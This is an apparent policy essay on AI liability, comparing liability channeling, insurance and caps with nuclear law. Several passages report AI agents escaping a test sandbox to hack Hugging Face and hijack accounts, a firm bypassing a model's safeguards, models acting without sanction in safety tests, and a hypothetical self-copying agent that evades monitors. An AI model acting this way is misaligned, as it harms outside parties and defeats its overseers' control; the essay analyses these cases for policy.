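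A single liable party also suits insurers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that exclusive or no-fault liability best fits a policy of relying on insurers to improve safety. Trout wrote it while working for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. The specialized insurer or mutual he favors could inspect a few major developers closely, but nobody could do that for a million deployers.

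The same article argues that insurers have less room to improve safety in product accidents, because customers already press sellers to make products safe. The supplier whose database the agent broke into was not a customer, so it could not apply that pressure. Exclusive liability therefore makes most sense for harm to outsiders. The developer and the retailer can divide their own losses by contract.

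### Keeping deployers and users careful

If only the developer is liable, the 50 careless deployers have no financial reason to spend $40,000 a year each on an approval step, because somebody else pays for the harm it would prevent. Nuclear law weakens suppliers' incentives in the same way, but the regulator inspects reactors, whereas nobody licenses a retailer's accounting agent.

The developer can shift some of the cost back to deployers through its prices. Each of the 50 deployers adds $1.2 million a year to the preventable harm. If the developer charged that much extra to deployers who let agents move money without approval, they would spend $40,000 to avoid the charge. The developer could also require deployers to repay part of any award their carelessness caused.

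These contracts work only if the developer can see how its customers use the model and the customers can pay what they promise. A rival developer might offer looser terms to win business, although strict liability would make that expensive for the rival too. The law must also allow these contracts, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill would void them. Voiding them is reasonable when victims can sue the deployer directly, as they can under that bill, but if only the developer were liable, careless deployers would have almost nothing to lose.

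Putting a price on harm through liability will not deter criminals. A cybersecurity executive told a Senate hearing on rogue AI that a model had guided attackers into a water facility's control network, where they attempted more than 2,800 credential attacks (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Prosecutors could still charge the attackers even if the developer were exclusively liable for the damages.

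Channeling liability to the developer need not shield attackers from paying. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, a nuclear operator that has paid victims can recover the money from an individual who intended to cause the damage, or where a written contract provides for it. Victims get paid without waiting for the operator to find the culprit. This right of recourse will rarely recover much from criminals, so its main value is in making a solvent wrongdoer bear the loss instead of the developer's insurer.

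Careless deployers fall outside the convention rule because they don't intend any damage. An AI statute could also allow recourse against a deployer that knowingly disabled a safeguard or broke the developer's conditions of use. The Hawley–Murphy bill contains a possible test which, as 葉 describes it, would make an agent's operator liable if the operator knew that the agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

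The bill uses these tests to decide whom to punish and whom victims can sue, so the supplier in the accounting example would have to prove what each company knew. If the operator's test were used for recourse instead, the developer and the retailer would argue over that in a later case, after the supplier had been paid.

Recourse can also deter suppliers and users. Foreign equipment makers stayed away from India partly because its nuclear operators could seek compensation from them, and a hospital might likewise refuse to use AI if a developer could pursue it for billions. To reduce this risk, a statute could limit recourse against a careless deployer to the insurance that a deployer of its size would normally carry, with no limit for anyone who meant to do harm.

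### Legal or economic channeling

Under legal channeling, the supplier could sue only the developer. Under economic channeling, it could also sue the retailer, the fine-tuner and the cloud host, but the developer's insurance would pay whatever they owed.

The risk of being sued may still matter a great deal to a bank or hospital that depends on its reputation, but it matters less to a small, little-known firm. Neither faces the threat of paying damages any longer, though that threat would have affected both.

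An insurer could restore part of that threat with a deductible, the amount the deployer pays before coverage begins. Suppose requiring approval costs a deployer $40,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $600 million accident by 0.2 percentage points. With a $1 million deductible, that reduction would save the deployer only $2,000 a year on average. The deductible would have to reach $20 million for the precaution to pay for itself, and many deployers could not pay that much. Charging more in advance for risky uses avoids this problem, because the deployer pays whether or not an accident happens.

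Economic channeling also scales badly. The congressional report on the 1957 Act gave the example of an aircraft that crashes into a reactor because of poor maintenance, and the scheme would protect the airline too. Such crashes are rare and a reactor has a limited number of suppliers, but a popular model has millions of users. A policy covering all of them would insure people the developer has never met, including some who meant to do harm.

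More defendants mean more lawyers, and legal fees were already a large part of what insurers paid for Three Mile Island. Legal channeling avoids much of this expense, but it creates disputes over who counts as the developer. If the software firm's fine-tuning removed the model's safeguards, the original developer will argue that the firm made a different model. A statute could settle this by treating anyone who substantially weakens a model's safeguards as the developer of the new version. The European Union's AI Act similarly transfers safety duties to a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system.

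For models that a developer runs on its own service, legal channeling with a right of recourse looks better than the economic channeling used in the United States. It gives victims one defendant and still lets the developer recover money from a reckless deployer. Economic channeling allows a lawsuit against that deployer, but the deployer is shielded from most of the financial effect.

### Testing the rules on the Hugging Face breach

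The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face is a useful test case because the harm fell on an uninvolved company. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives the clearest account. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated system without internet access. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model.

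OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw and stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, puts the number of agents at about 700, while 葉 puts it at about 1,200. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible.

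OpenAI's position worsened in September, when reports emerged that its agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May (Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses*, 2026). California sued in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified.

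OpenAI trained the models, deployed them and set their task, so both kinds of channeling lead to the same company, as does ordinary law. Lopez observes that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. The breach is good evidence for making developers liable when they use their own models, but it offers little evidence on whether they should be liable for what their customers do. Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their models, often with fewer safeguards than the public gets, so accidents from developers' own use may be common.

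Channeling would still affect other possible defendants. Someone whose Hugging Face account the agents hijacked might sue Hugging Face for weak security, and Hugging Face might sue the supplier of the flawed software. Legal channeling would bar both claims and leave OpenAI to pay. Under economic channeling, the account holder could sue Hugging Face, but OpenAI's insurance would cover the award.

Hugging Face had an obvious defendant but did not get compensation quickly. It asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and a full record of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). A few days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the companies were having "good conversations". Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*,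 took Delangue's remarks as a hint that his company was too small to fight a frontier developer in court.

Others have sued instead. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, wants a court to bar OpenAI from unauthorized access to computers. California wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. Neither remedy would compensate Hugging Face. Compulsory insurance and strict liability might have helped Hugging Face more than a rule about whom to sue, but only if the loss was large enough to trigger the scheme, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited.

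The choice of rule would matter if a security firm had licensed the same model, switched off its filters and run the test on rented servers.

| Rule | Whom Hugging Face could sue | Who would pay | What the security firm would risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | The developer, the security firm and the cloud host | Whoever the court found liable | Its share of the damages, or all of them |
| Legal channeling without recourse | The developer | The developer and its insurer, up to the cap | Higher prices or the loss of its license |
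| Legal channeling with recourse | The developer | The developer and its insurer, up to the cap | A later claim from the developer |
| Economic channeling | All three | The developer's insurance, up to one shared cap | A lawsuit and bad publicity |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | The developer and the security firm | Either or both, depending on what they knew and did | Damages and prosecution |

The security firm chose to switch off the filters, so letting it pay nothing would be hard to defend. But the developer agreed to supply a model whose filters a customer could switch off, and it probably knew more than the firm about what the model might do. Recourse lets a court weigh both decisions after Hugging Face has received its compensation.

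### Open-weight models

All of this depends on the developer being able to monitor its model and turn it off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone can download and run them. It then cannot monitor what users do, fix a flaw in every copy or withdraw the model. Users can also remove the safeguards. According to 葉, the British security company Mindgard got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

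The developer decides whether to publish the model, knowing that it cannot reverse the release. Before publishing, it can test the model and leave dangerous material out of the training data. These are reasons to hold it liable for dangers it should have found before publication, but not to make it the only defendant for whatever anyone does with the model over the next ten years.

Making the developer exclusively liable could leave victims worse off than ordinary law does. If an American hospital ran an agent on a Chinese open-weight model and the agent damaged another company's systems, that company would lose its claim against the hospital, which has assets and insurance. It could sue only the developer, which might have no American assets for a court to seize. A small research group that published a model for free would be no easier to collect from, even if it were based in Boston.

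Open-weight models are also harder to insure. An insurer can make a developer pause a risky service or stop covering the service the next year, but neither step removes copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The risk continues for as long as anyone uses those copies, so the premium would have to cover future uses that nobody can yet describe.

More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that the models expand defensive capabilities and increase transparency. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks open-weight models are more likely to do the opposite. Both sides have commercial interests in the answer. Whichever side is right, requiring every open-weight developer to insure against harm from all later uses could amount to a ban.

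A better rule would make the developer the sole defendant only while it carried the required insurance, from an insurer that American victims could reach. Otherwise, victims could sue anyone responsible under ordinary law, including the developer and the deployer. Most open-weight models would probably fall under ordinary law, so a hospital that chose one would have to check its own insurance. Cloud hosts could have a separate duty to cut off a dangerous agent once someone warned them about it.

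The hardest case is an agent that nobody controls. Lopez imagines one that copies itself to a rented server and pays its bills from a cryptocurrency wallet that only it can use. Nobody has documented such an agent, though he thinks current technology could produce one. If the agent ran on a developer's own service, the victim would need to identify only the model, and the developer's insurance would pay. If it ran on open weights, the victim might find neither an owner nor an insured developer. The cloud host could shut the agent down, but unless the host had ignored a warning, it would have a strong argument that it owed the victim nothing.

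## Estimating the risk without a loss record

Insurers usually price a risk from the number and cost of past accidents. A developer that had to insure against an AI catastrophe would need a price for something that has never happened. Reactor owners had the same problem in 1957, when there were hardly any commercial reactors, let alone accidents. Over the next 35 years, officials, engineers and insurers estimated how often a reactor would fail. Their estimates differed by a factor of a thousand or more, partly because they were for different events.

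### Worst cases and guesses

While Congress was considering the Price-Anderson Act, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated how much harm a reactor accident could do. It published the results in the AEC's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), better known as WASH-740. Brookhaven assumed a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. In the worst case, the reactor suddenly lost its coolant, and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed.

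A severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of property damage, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The $560 million liability cap that Congress adopted in 1957 would have covered 8 percent of the property damage.

Brookhaven could calculate the damage from a reactor accident but not its probability. The AEC polled experts and settled on about a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, though it admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure (Wellock 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

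In 1964 Congress asked for an update. Reactors had grown, which raised the worst case to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion of damage. The AEC hired a contractor to show how unlikely such an accident was. From the little operating data available, the contractor could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. Another method, which mixed judgment with failure data, gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff considered the estimates useless, and the agency never published the update.

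The reactor manufacturer General Electric put the chance of a reactor failing to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. If a liability scheme relied on AI developers' own estimates of their accident risk, those estimates could be similarly optimistic.

### Fault trees and the Rasmussen study

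In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to make a better estimate. His team used fault trees, which Bell Labs had developed for the American missile program. An analyst starts with a failure, such as the loss of cooling, and works backward to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. The analyst then calculates the failure rate of the whole system from the failure rates of its parts.

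Suppose a reactor loses cooling only if two pumps both fail, and each pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together once in 10,000 times. But if a fire also knocks out both pumps once in 1,000 times, the combined rate rises to about one in 900. Better pumps would lower that rate only slightly, and an analyst who left out the fire would underestimate it by a factor of about eleven. A shared cause has defeated the backups at a real reactor in West Germany, where a manufacturing defect disabled the shutdown relays.

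Rasmussen's 1975 study, WASH-1400, estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, with a range of once in 4,000 to once in 100,000. Its worst case was 3,300 early deaths and $14 billion of property damage, according to *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor*, an account by the Canadian campaign group CCNR. But the study described non-nuclear events as about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people.

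Critics attacked the study's comparisons, data and calculations, and in 1979 the NRC partly rejected it. Yet the study had identified weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident later that year. GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, later advised the NRC to use such risk estimates only to supplement its usual engineering methods, because there were so few accidents to check them against. Fault trees proved more useful for finding weaknesses to fix than for estimating the risk an insurer would cover.

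### What insurers' premiums implied

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that nuclear insurers judged the risk better than the government did. Its evidence comes from Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, who worked backward from the premiums reactor owners were paying in 1981 (*Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, 1981).

The average reactor paid $380,000 a year for $160 million of liability cover. About 30 percent went on expenses, leaving $266,000 for claims. If a serious accident cost the insurers $92.5 million on average, that would pay for one about every 350 reactor-years. After adjusting for refunds and investment income, and comparing the result with property insurance, Chernick and colleagues concluded that insurers were pricing for roughly one serious accident in 400 reactor-years. Their estimates ranged from one in 200 to one in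 750.

That rate is 50 times the one in WASH-1400, but the two describe different events. The insurers were pricing accidents that would cost them tens of millions of dollars, as Three Mile Island did even though little radiation escaped. WASH-1400 estimated the rate of core melts and predicted that most would do less than $1 million of damage to outsiders' property. Chernick and colleagues warned that the figures were not strictly comparable.

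The timing also weakens the case that the insurers showed foresight. They set the 1981 premiums after Three Mile Island. By then, large American reactors had run for 416 reactor-years and had one such accident, so an insurer could have reached one in 400 by counting. Chernick and colleagues mention one estimate from before the accident, one in 1,700, which another researcher had drawn from a 1973 premium by a different method. A study of 1981 premiums can't establish the claim in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) that nuclear pricing was remarkably accurate at least as early as the 1970s.

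Trout's longer article cites an NRC review, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), as proof that the insurers were right. The review describes how NRC staff examined near misses at American reactors and estimated the chance that each would have gone on to damage the core. They added up these chances for each year and divided by the number of reactor-years. The resulting index fell substantially after the 1970s.

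Taylor was confident about the trend but warned of large uncertainties in the absolute level, which is needed to compare the insurers with Rasmussen. The review does not mention insurers.

An earlier report from the same research supports Trout better. According to a 1982 NRC memo, it estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, or one every 220 to 590 reactor-years. According to a letter from the NRC (1983), the industry's safety institute replied that this was 30 times too high, partly because the institute gave credit for repairs made since Three Mile Island.

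| Estimate | Event | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| AEC expert poll, 1957 | Worst-case release | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| WASH-1400, 1975 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1973 premium | Large liability claim | 1 in 1,700 |
| Chernick and colleagues, 1981 premiums | Accident causing a very large insurance claim | About 1 in 400 |
| NRC research, 1982 | Severe core damage | 1 in 220 to 1 in 590 |
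| Taylor, 1992 | Near misses, weighted by severity | Trend only |

American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. At the insurers' rate of one in 400 reactor-years, there would probably have been ten or more. Either that rate was too high or the repairs after Three Mile Island made reactors much safer, as Taylor's index suggests. The record is reasonable evidence that insurers can correct an optimistic official estimate after an accident has exposed it, but it does little to show that they can price a catastrophe before the first one happens.

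### Why AI is harder to estimate

Rasmussen's team had several advantages that nobody estimating AI risk has. A reactor keeps much the same design for decades, so records of how often its pumps and valves fail stay useful. AI developers replace their models within months, and attackers change just as quickly. CSIS cites an insurance broker's finding that the time from a software flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026.

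Reactors also tend to fail one at a time, whereas a faulty model could fail for thousands of customers on the same day. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Such a mistake is like the fire that disables both pumps in the fault-tree example, but it could disable every customer's system.

Engineers broadly agree that in a reactor accident the core loses cooling, overheats and releases radioactive material. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which treats nuclear power as the most direct parallel to frontier AI, concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear by comparison. An analyst listing possible AI accidents would probably have included a criminal using a model to hack a company, but might not have thought of a model hacking a company to find the answers to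 a test.

The amount of radioactive material in a reactor also limits the damage, which is why Brookhaven could calculate a worst case. Nothing similar limits the damage from software that can copy itself or run on millions of computers, so any worst case for AI depends on how far the analyst chooses to extend the scenario.

Trout emphasizes that AI is easier to test than a reactor. Developers can test a model thousands of times at little cost, but nobody can repeatedly melt down reactors to study the results. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests, or about 8 percent. Nobody had a comparable measurement for reactors in 1957. But this figure measures misbehavior in tests, and an insurer needs to know how often ordinary use leads to expensive accidents.

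### The insurability test

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Five concern pricing: whether losses are random, how large the biggest could be, how large the average is, how often losses occur, and whether the customer knows much more about the risk than the insurer. Two concern whether insurers can charge enough and offer useful amounts of cover. The other two are consistency with public policy and with the law.

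In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three of them, raised significant problems with five and met one. CSIS names maximum loss and unequal information as two of the failures, but gives the third as average loss in one passage and loss frequency in another.

The maximum loss is hard to estimate because one defect could affect so many customers. Losses also vary so widely that an insurer would find their average almost useless for predicting the next claim. A false answer from Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used AI-generated video of its executives. Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion.

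A customer knows how it uses AI and the insurer usually doesn't, so the insurer can neither screen out the riskiest buyers nor control moral hazard. This information problem should be easier to fix for the few frontier developers than for businesses in general.

A risk that fails the insurability criteria can still be insured. Nuclear power in 1957 had an enormous maximum loss and no record of how often losses occurred, yet insurers sold $60 million of cover per plant. They could do this because the policy limit capped their losses. For AI, the criteria may therefore be a better guide to how much cover insurers will sell than to whether they will sell any.

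### The market in 2026

Insurers have been preparing to stop covering AI under ordinary business policies. State regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, according to an April 2026 press report that CSIS cites. More than 60 property and casualty insurers applied for such exclusions that year. W.R. Berkley proposed an exclusion that would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant might lose coverage merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI.

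Insurers might not use the exclusion even after it is approved, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. Many older policies still cover AI because they don't mention it. In a July 2026 report, an AI insurance company and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from such policies. If so, insurers are already carrying most of this risk without charging for it.

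Specialist insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI, but the amounts are small. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. Munich Re offers narrower cover that pays out if a customer's model falls below an agreed level of accuracy. This risk is much easier to price than a catastrophe because the insurer can test the model beforehand.

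Frontier developers can buy more cover, but still far too little for a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through Aon. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports, based on conversations with insurers, that a few might sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. Trout expects nobody would sell cover much above $500 million.

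At those prices, 6 to 10 percent of the limit, a developer would pay 25 to 40 times as much for each dollar of liability cover as the average reactor did in 1981, when cover cost about 0.24 percent of the limit. By the method that Chernick and colleagues used, with 30 percent set aside for expenses, these premiums would pay for a full-limit loss every 14 to 24 years. Insurers may expect such a loss far less often. They charge extra when they are unsure, and an outsider can't tell how much of the price reflects their estimate of the danger and how much is the extra charge for uncertainty.

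### Ways to produce an estimate

**Causal modeling.** An insurer could build the equivalent of a fault tree for AI. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agent tests a year. An agent escapes in one test out of 100, monitoring misses one escape in 10, and one missed escape in 1,000 causes $1 billion of damage. Multiplying these figures gives a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion accident each year.

But an agent clever enough to escape may also be good at avoiding the monitors. If monitoring misses half of all escapes, the annual chance rises to about 5 percent. Testing could improve the estimates for escape and monitoring, but the one-in-1,000 figure would remain a guess, and the answer depends on it as heavily as on the other two. Even so, the insurer would learn that better monitoring could cut the risk to a fifth, and that it would be useful to require it of customers.

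**Scenario exercises.** Every year since 2016, the U.S. Treasury has asked insurers how much they would lose in an imagined terrorist attack. Taking part became compulsory in 2017 for all but small insurers. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The Treasury supplies the exact location and the length of the outage, and each insurer works out what its policies would pay.

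Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI. It would be cheap, since the whole terrorism insurance program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. It could also uncover AI risks that insurers do not realize they are covering. Before the September 11 attacks, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks cost them $32.5 billion.

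This kind of exercise estimates damage, as Brookhaven did in 1957, but not probability, so its results would be more useful for deciding how much insurance to require than for setting a premium. Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of insurance work to reduce the emphasis on implausible catastrophes, but the terrorism exercise gives little support for this, because the Treasury chooses the scenario and insurers only calculate its cost.

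Surveying experts is quick, and for some dangers it may be the only source of estimates. But nobody could check the answer to the AEC's 1957 poll for decades, and experts who worked with reactors had reasons to think them safe. Similarly, most people who understand frontier models well work for the companies that build them. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* suggests scoring experts with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method meant to reward honest answers that nobody can yet verify.

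**Catastrophe bonds.** AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising money from investors instead of insurers, as insurers already do for hurricanes and earthquakes:

1. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets.
2. The developer pays them a yearly return, much like an insurance premium.
3. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, some or all of the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it.
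4. If none occurs before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2 percent of the cover each year and adds four to six times that amount to attract investors, for a total annual cost of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. That is about 1.2 to 1.7 times what OpenAI reportedly has now, but all five companies would share it. But the money would already be set aside when victims needed it, whereas the nuclear industry pool relies on promises to pay.

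AI Frontiers suggests that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would show that the risk was higher than developers had assumed, but it might only show that investors disliked the timing of the losses. A serious AI accident would probably also bring down AI companies' share prices, so investors would lose money on both at once. A successful sale wouldn't reveal the probability either. A 10 percent return could reflect a 2 percent expected loss if investors were very nervous, or a 3.3 percent expected loss if they were calmer.

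### Whether a crude price is good enough

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that any of this will make AI companies more careful. Their 2025 study covers cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to become an established business. By CSIS's account, they found that cyber insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, asked too little about customers' security, and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Insurers also reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance further attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff recommend that regulators require standardized data on AI incidents instead of waiting for insurers to collect it.

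Trout accepts that insurers will struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one, but argues that they can still set premiums by a company's size, its industry and how widely it deploys its models. Cyber insurers priced their business well enough this way to stay profitable. In 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses, cyber claims in the United States came to only 32 percent of premiums. A premium that rises with use would still give developers a reason to slow down, even if it didn't depend on their precautions.

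The cyber insurance record is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Trout acknowledges, insurers protected themselves with exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. They may have priced ordinary attacks well but declined to cover the worst ones. A scheme for AI catastrophes could not let insurers exclude the worst losses.

Trout's point about activity still holds, but it answers only part of the objection. Suppose two developers each run their agents for 10 million hours a year, and one buys a $5 million safety system that halves its risk. If the insurer charges by the hour, both pay the same premium, so the careful developer gets no discount for its safety system. Either developer could lower its premium by running its agents less, but not by making them safer. An insurer can partly correct this by refusing to cover developers that lack basic safeguards, as cyber insurers now do with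 customers that lack multi-factor authentication.

The insurer must also base the premium on the right activity. A premium based on sales or customer numbers would not have reflected the risk of the Hugging Face breach, because the agents were working on OpenAI's own test and bringing in no revenue. Charging for the hours that agents run, including during the developer's internal use, would account for such cases. The developer would have to report those hours accurately, but an insurer could check them against computing records far more easily than it could estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

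## Setting the cap and measuring the subsidy

A legislature that caps liability has to choose an amount, and it should know how much of the risk that cap shifts onto other people. Congress set its first nuclear liability cap at $560 million without working out what an accident would cost. Economists' later estimates of the subsidy differ by a factor of 100.

### Where the $560 million came from

U.S. Congress' *Public Law 85-256* (1957) set the liability limit at $500 million plus the required private insurance, which was $60 million at the time. James Ramey, staff director of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, proposed the $500 million figure. He had no hard evidence of what an accident might cost and took the midpoint between zero and a billion dollars, according to *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, a chapter of Mazuzan and Walker's history. Ramey told Johnson (1990), in *Nuclear Power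 and the Price-Anderson Act*, that he had "cut it down the middle" between companies that wanted unlimited indemnity and members of Congress who wanted none.

The committee heard the damage estimates only after it had chosen the $500 million figure. In May 1956 AEC commissioner Willard Libby put the worst-case property damage from a reactor producing 100,000 kilowatts of heat at $50 million to $200 million. Senator Anderson asked him whether there was any point in discussing losses above $500 million. Four weeks later the AEC sent revised figures showing that the worst case could reach $900 million for a plant producing 200,000 kilowatts of electricity, the size of the Dresden plant in Illinois, but the committee kept the $500 million figure.

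Representative Sterling Cole had proposed a cap of twice a plant's construction cost, which would at least have risen as plants became more expensive. AEC staff considered similar formulas for how much insurance each operator should carry and rejected them all. They thought simple formulas ignored important factors and complicated ones rested on too many arbitrary assumptions.

The 1957 limit also included the cost of investigating claims and defending lawsuits, so money spent on lawyers, a large part of the bill at Three Mile Island, counted against what victims could recover. An AI statute could avoid this by leaving legal costs outside the cap.

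Inflation had removed about 70 percent of the cap's value by 1982. After that, the cap grew by $5 million with each newly licensed reactor and reached $700 million, according to the NRC. GAO's *Nuclear regulation*, written before the Act was due to expire in 1987, concluded that the limit was too low to reasonably compensate victims of the worst accidents.

Even after the 1988 increase, the cap depends on the number of reactors. At present rates, each reactor that leaves the pool lowers the cap by about $166 million, although the remaining reactors are no safer. Earth Track, a critic of energy subsidies, notes that slow payment also reduces the value of the money. At 5 percent interest, $158 million paid in yearly installments of $24.7 million is worth about $139 million on the day of the first payment. A cap on AI liability should rise with prices and should not fall when a developer goes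 out of business.

### What the cap gives away

The subsidy is the expected loss above the cap. For each possible accident, multiply its yearly probability (*p*) by the amount by which its loss (*L*) exceeds the cap (*C*), then add up the results:

Yearly subsidy = Σ *p* × (*L* − *C*), for every accident where *L* is greater than *C*

With a $40 billion cap and a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a $500 billion loss, the subsidy is 0.001 × $460 billion, or $0.46 billion a year. If the chance is 1 percent, it is $4.6 billion. The government pays none of this in an ordinary year. Potential victims carry the risk, or taxpayers do if Congress would step in after a disaster.

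Raising the cap helps much more with some accidents than with others. The table adds a smaller accident to the example and doubles the cap.

| Accident | Yearly chance | Subsidy with a $40 billion cap | Subsidy with an $80 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion loss | 0.1% | $460 million | $420 million |
| $100 billion loss | 0.5% | $300 million | $100 million |
| Total | | $760 million | $520 million |

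Doubling the cap removes two-thirds of the subsidy for the $100 billion accident but only 9 percent for the $500 billion one. For the most extreme losses, the subsidy depends far more on the probability of an accident, which nobody knows, than on the cap Congress sets.

### Three estimates for nuclear power

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to get around the missing probabilities by using insurance prices. Their method had four steps:

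1. Start with the premium for the first $160 million of cover, about $400,000 a year per reactor.
2. Take off 30 percent for the insurer's costs and profit, which leaves $280,000 for expected claims.
3. Add the NRC's estimate of the worst case, a loss of $10 billion or more with a probability of 0.8 in a million per reactor-year.
4. Fit a curve that matches both figures and use it to estimate the expected loss above the cap.

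They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor-year under the $560 million cap and $22 million after the 1988 amendments.

Eight years later, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had wrongly assumed that insurers paid only for accidents costing up to $160 million. Insurers in fact paid the first $160 million of any accident, however large. The premium therefore covered part of the cost of catastrophes too, and implied fewer accidents overall than Dubin and Rothwell had estimated. The corrected subsidy was $13.3 million per reactor-year before the amendments and $2.3 million after.

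The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) estimated the subsidy from engineering studies instead of premiums. It took accident probabilities from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia and damage estimates from an Energy Department study of the Limerick plant near Philadelphia, valuing each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. The resulting subsidy was about $600,000 per reactor-year, less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant.

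| Estimate | Basis for the probabilities | Large accident assumed | Subsidy per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | Premiums and an NRC worst case | $10 billion or more | $60 million, then $22 million after 1988 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | The same, with the insurance terms corrected | $10 billion or more | $13.3 million, then $2.3 million after 1988 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Engineering studies | About $500 billion | $600,000, with a $10 billion cap |

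Part of the spread in subsidy estimates comes from the different caps and part from the insurance mistake. Most of the rest comes from the choice to trust either insurers or engineers about rare accidents.

Some of the arithmetic is also hard to follow. The Congressional Budget Office describes a $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years. Multiplying those figures gives $15,000 a year, but the office published a result 40 times as large and doesn't explain the difference.

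The corrected academic figure has a similar problem. If no accident cost more than $10 billion, a subsidy of $2.3 million per reactor-year above a $7 billion cap would require an accident that exceeded the cap at least once every 1,300 reactor-years or so. The NRC estimate used in the calculation was once in 1.25 million. Accidents costing far more than $10 billion could account for some of the difference.

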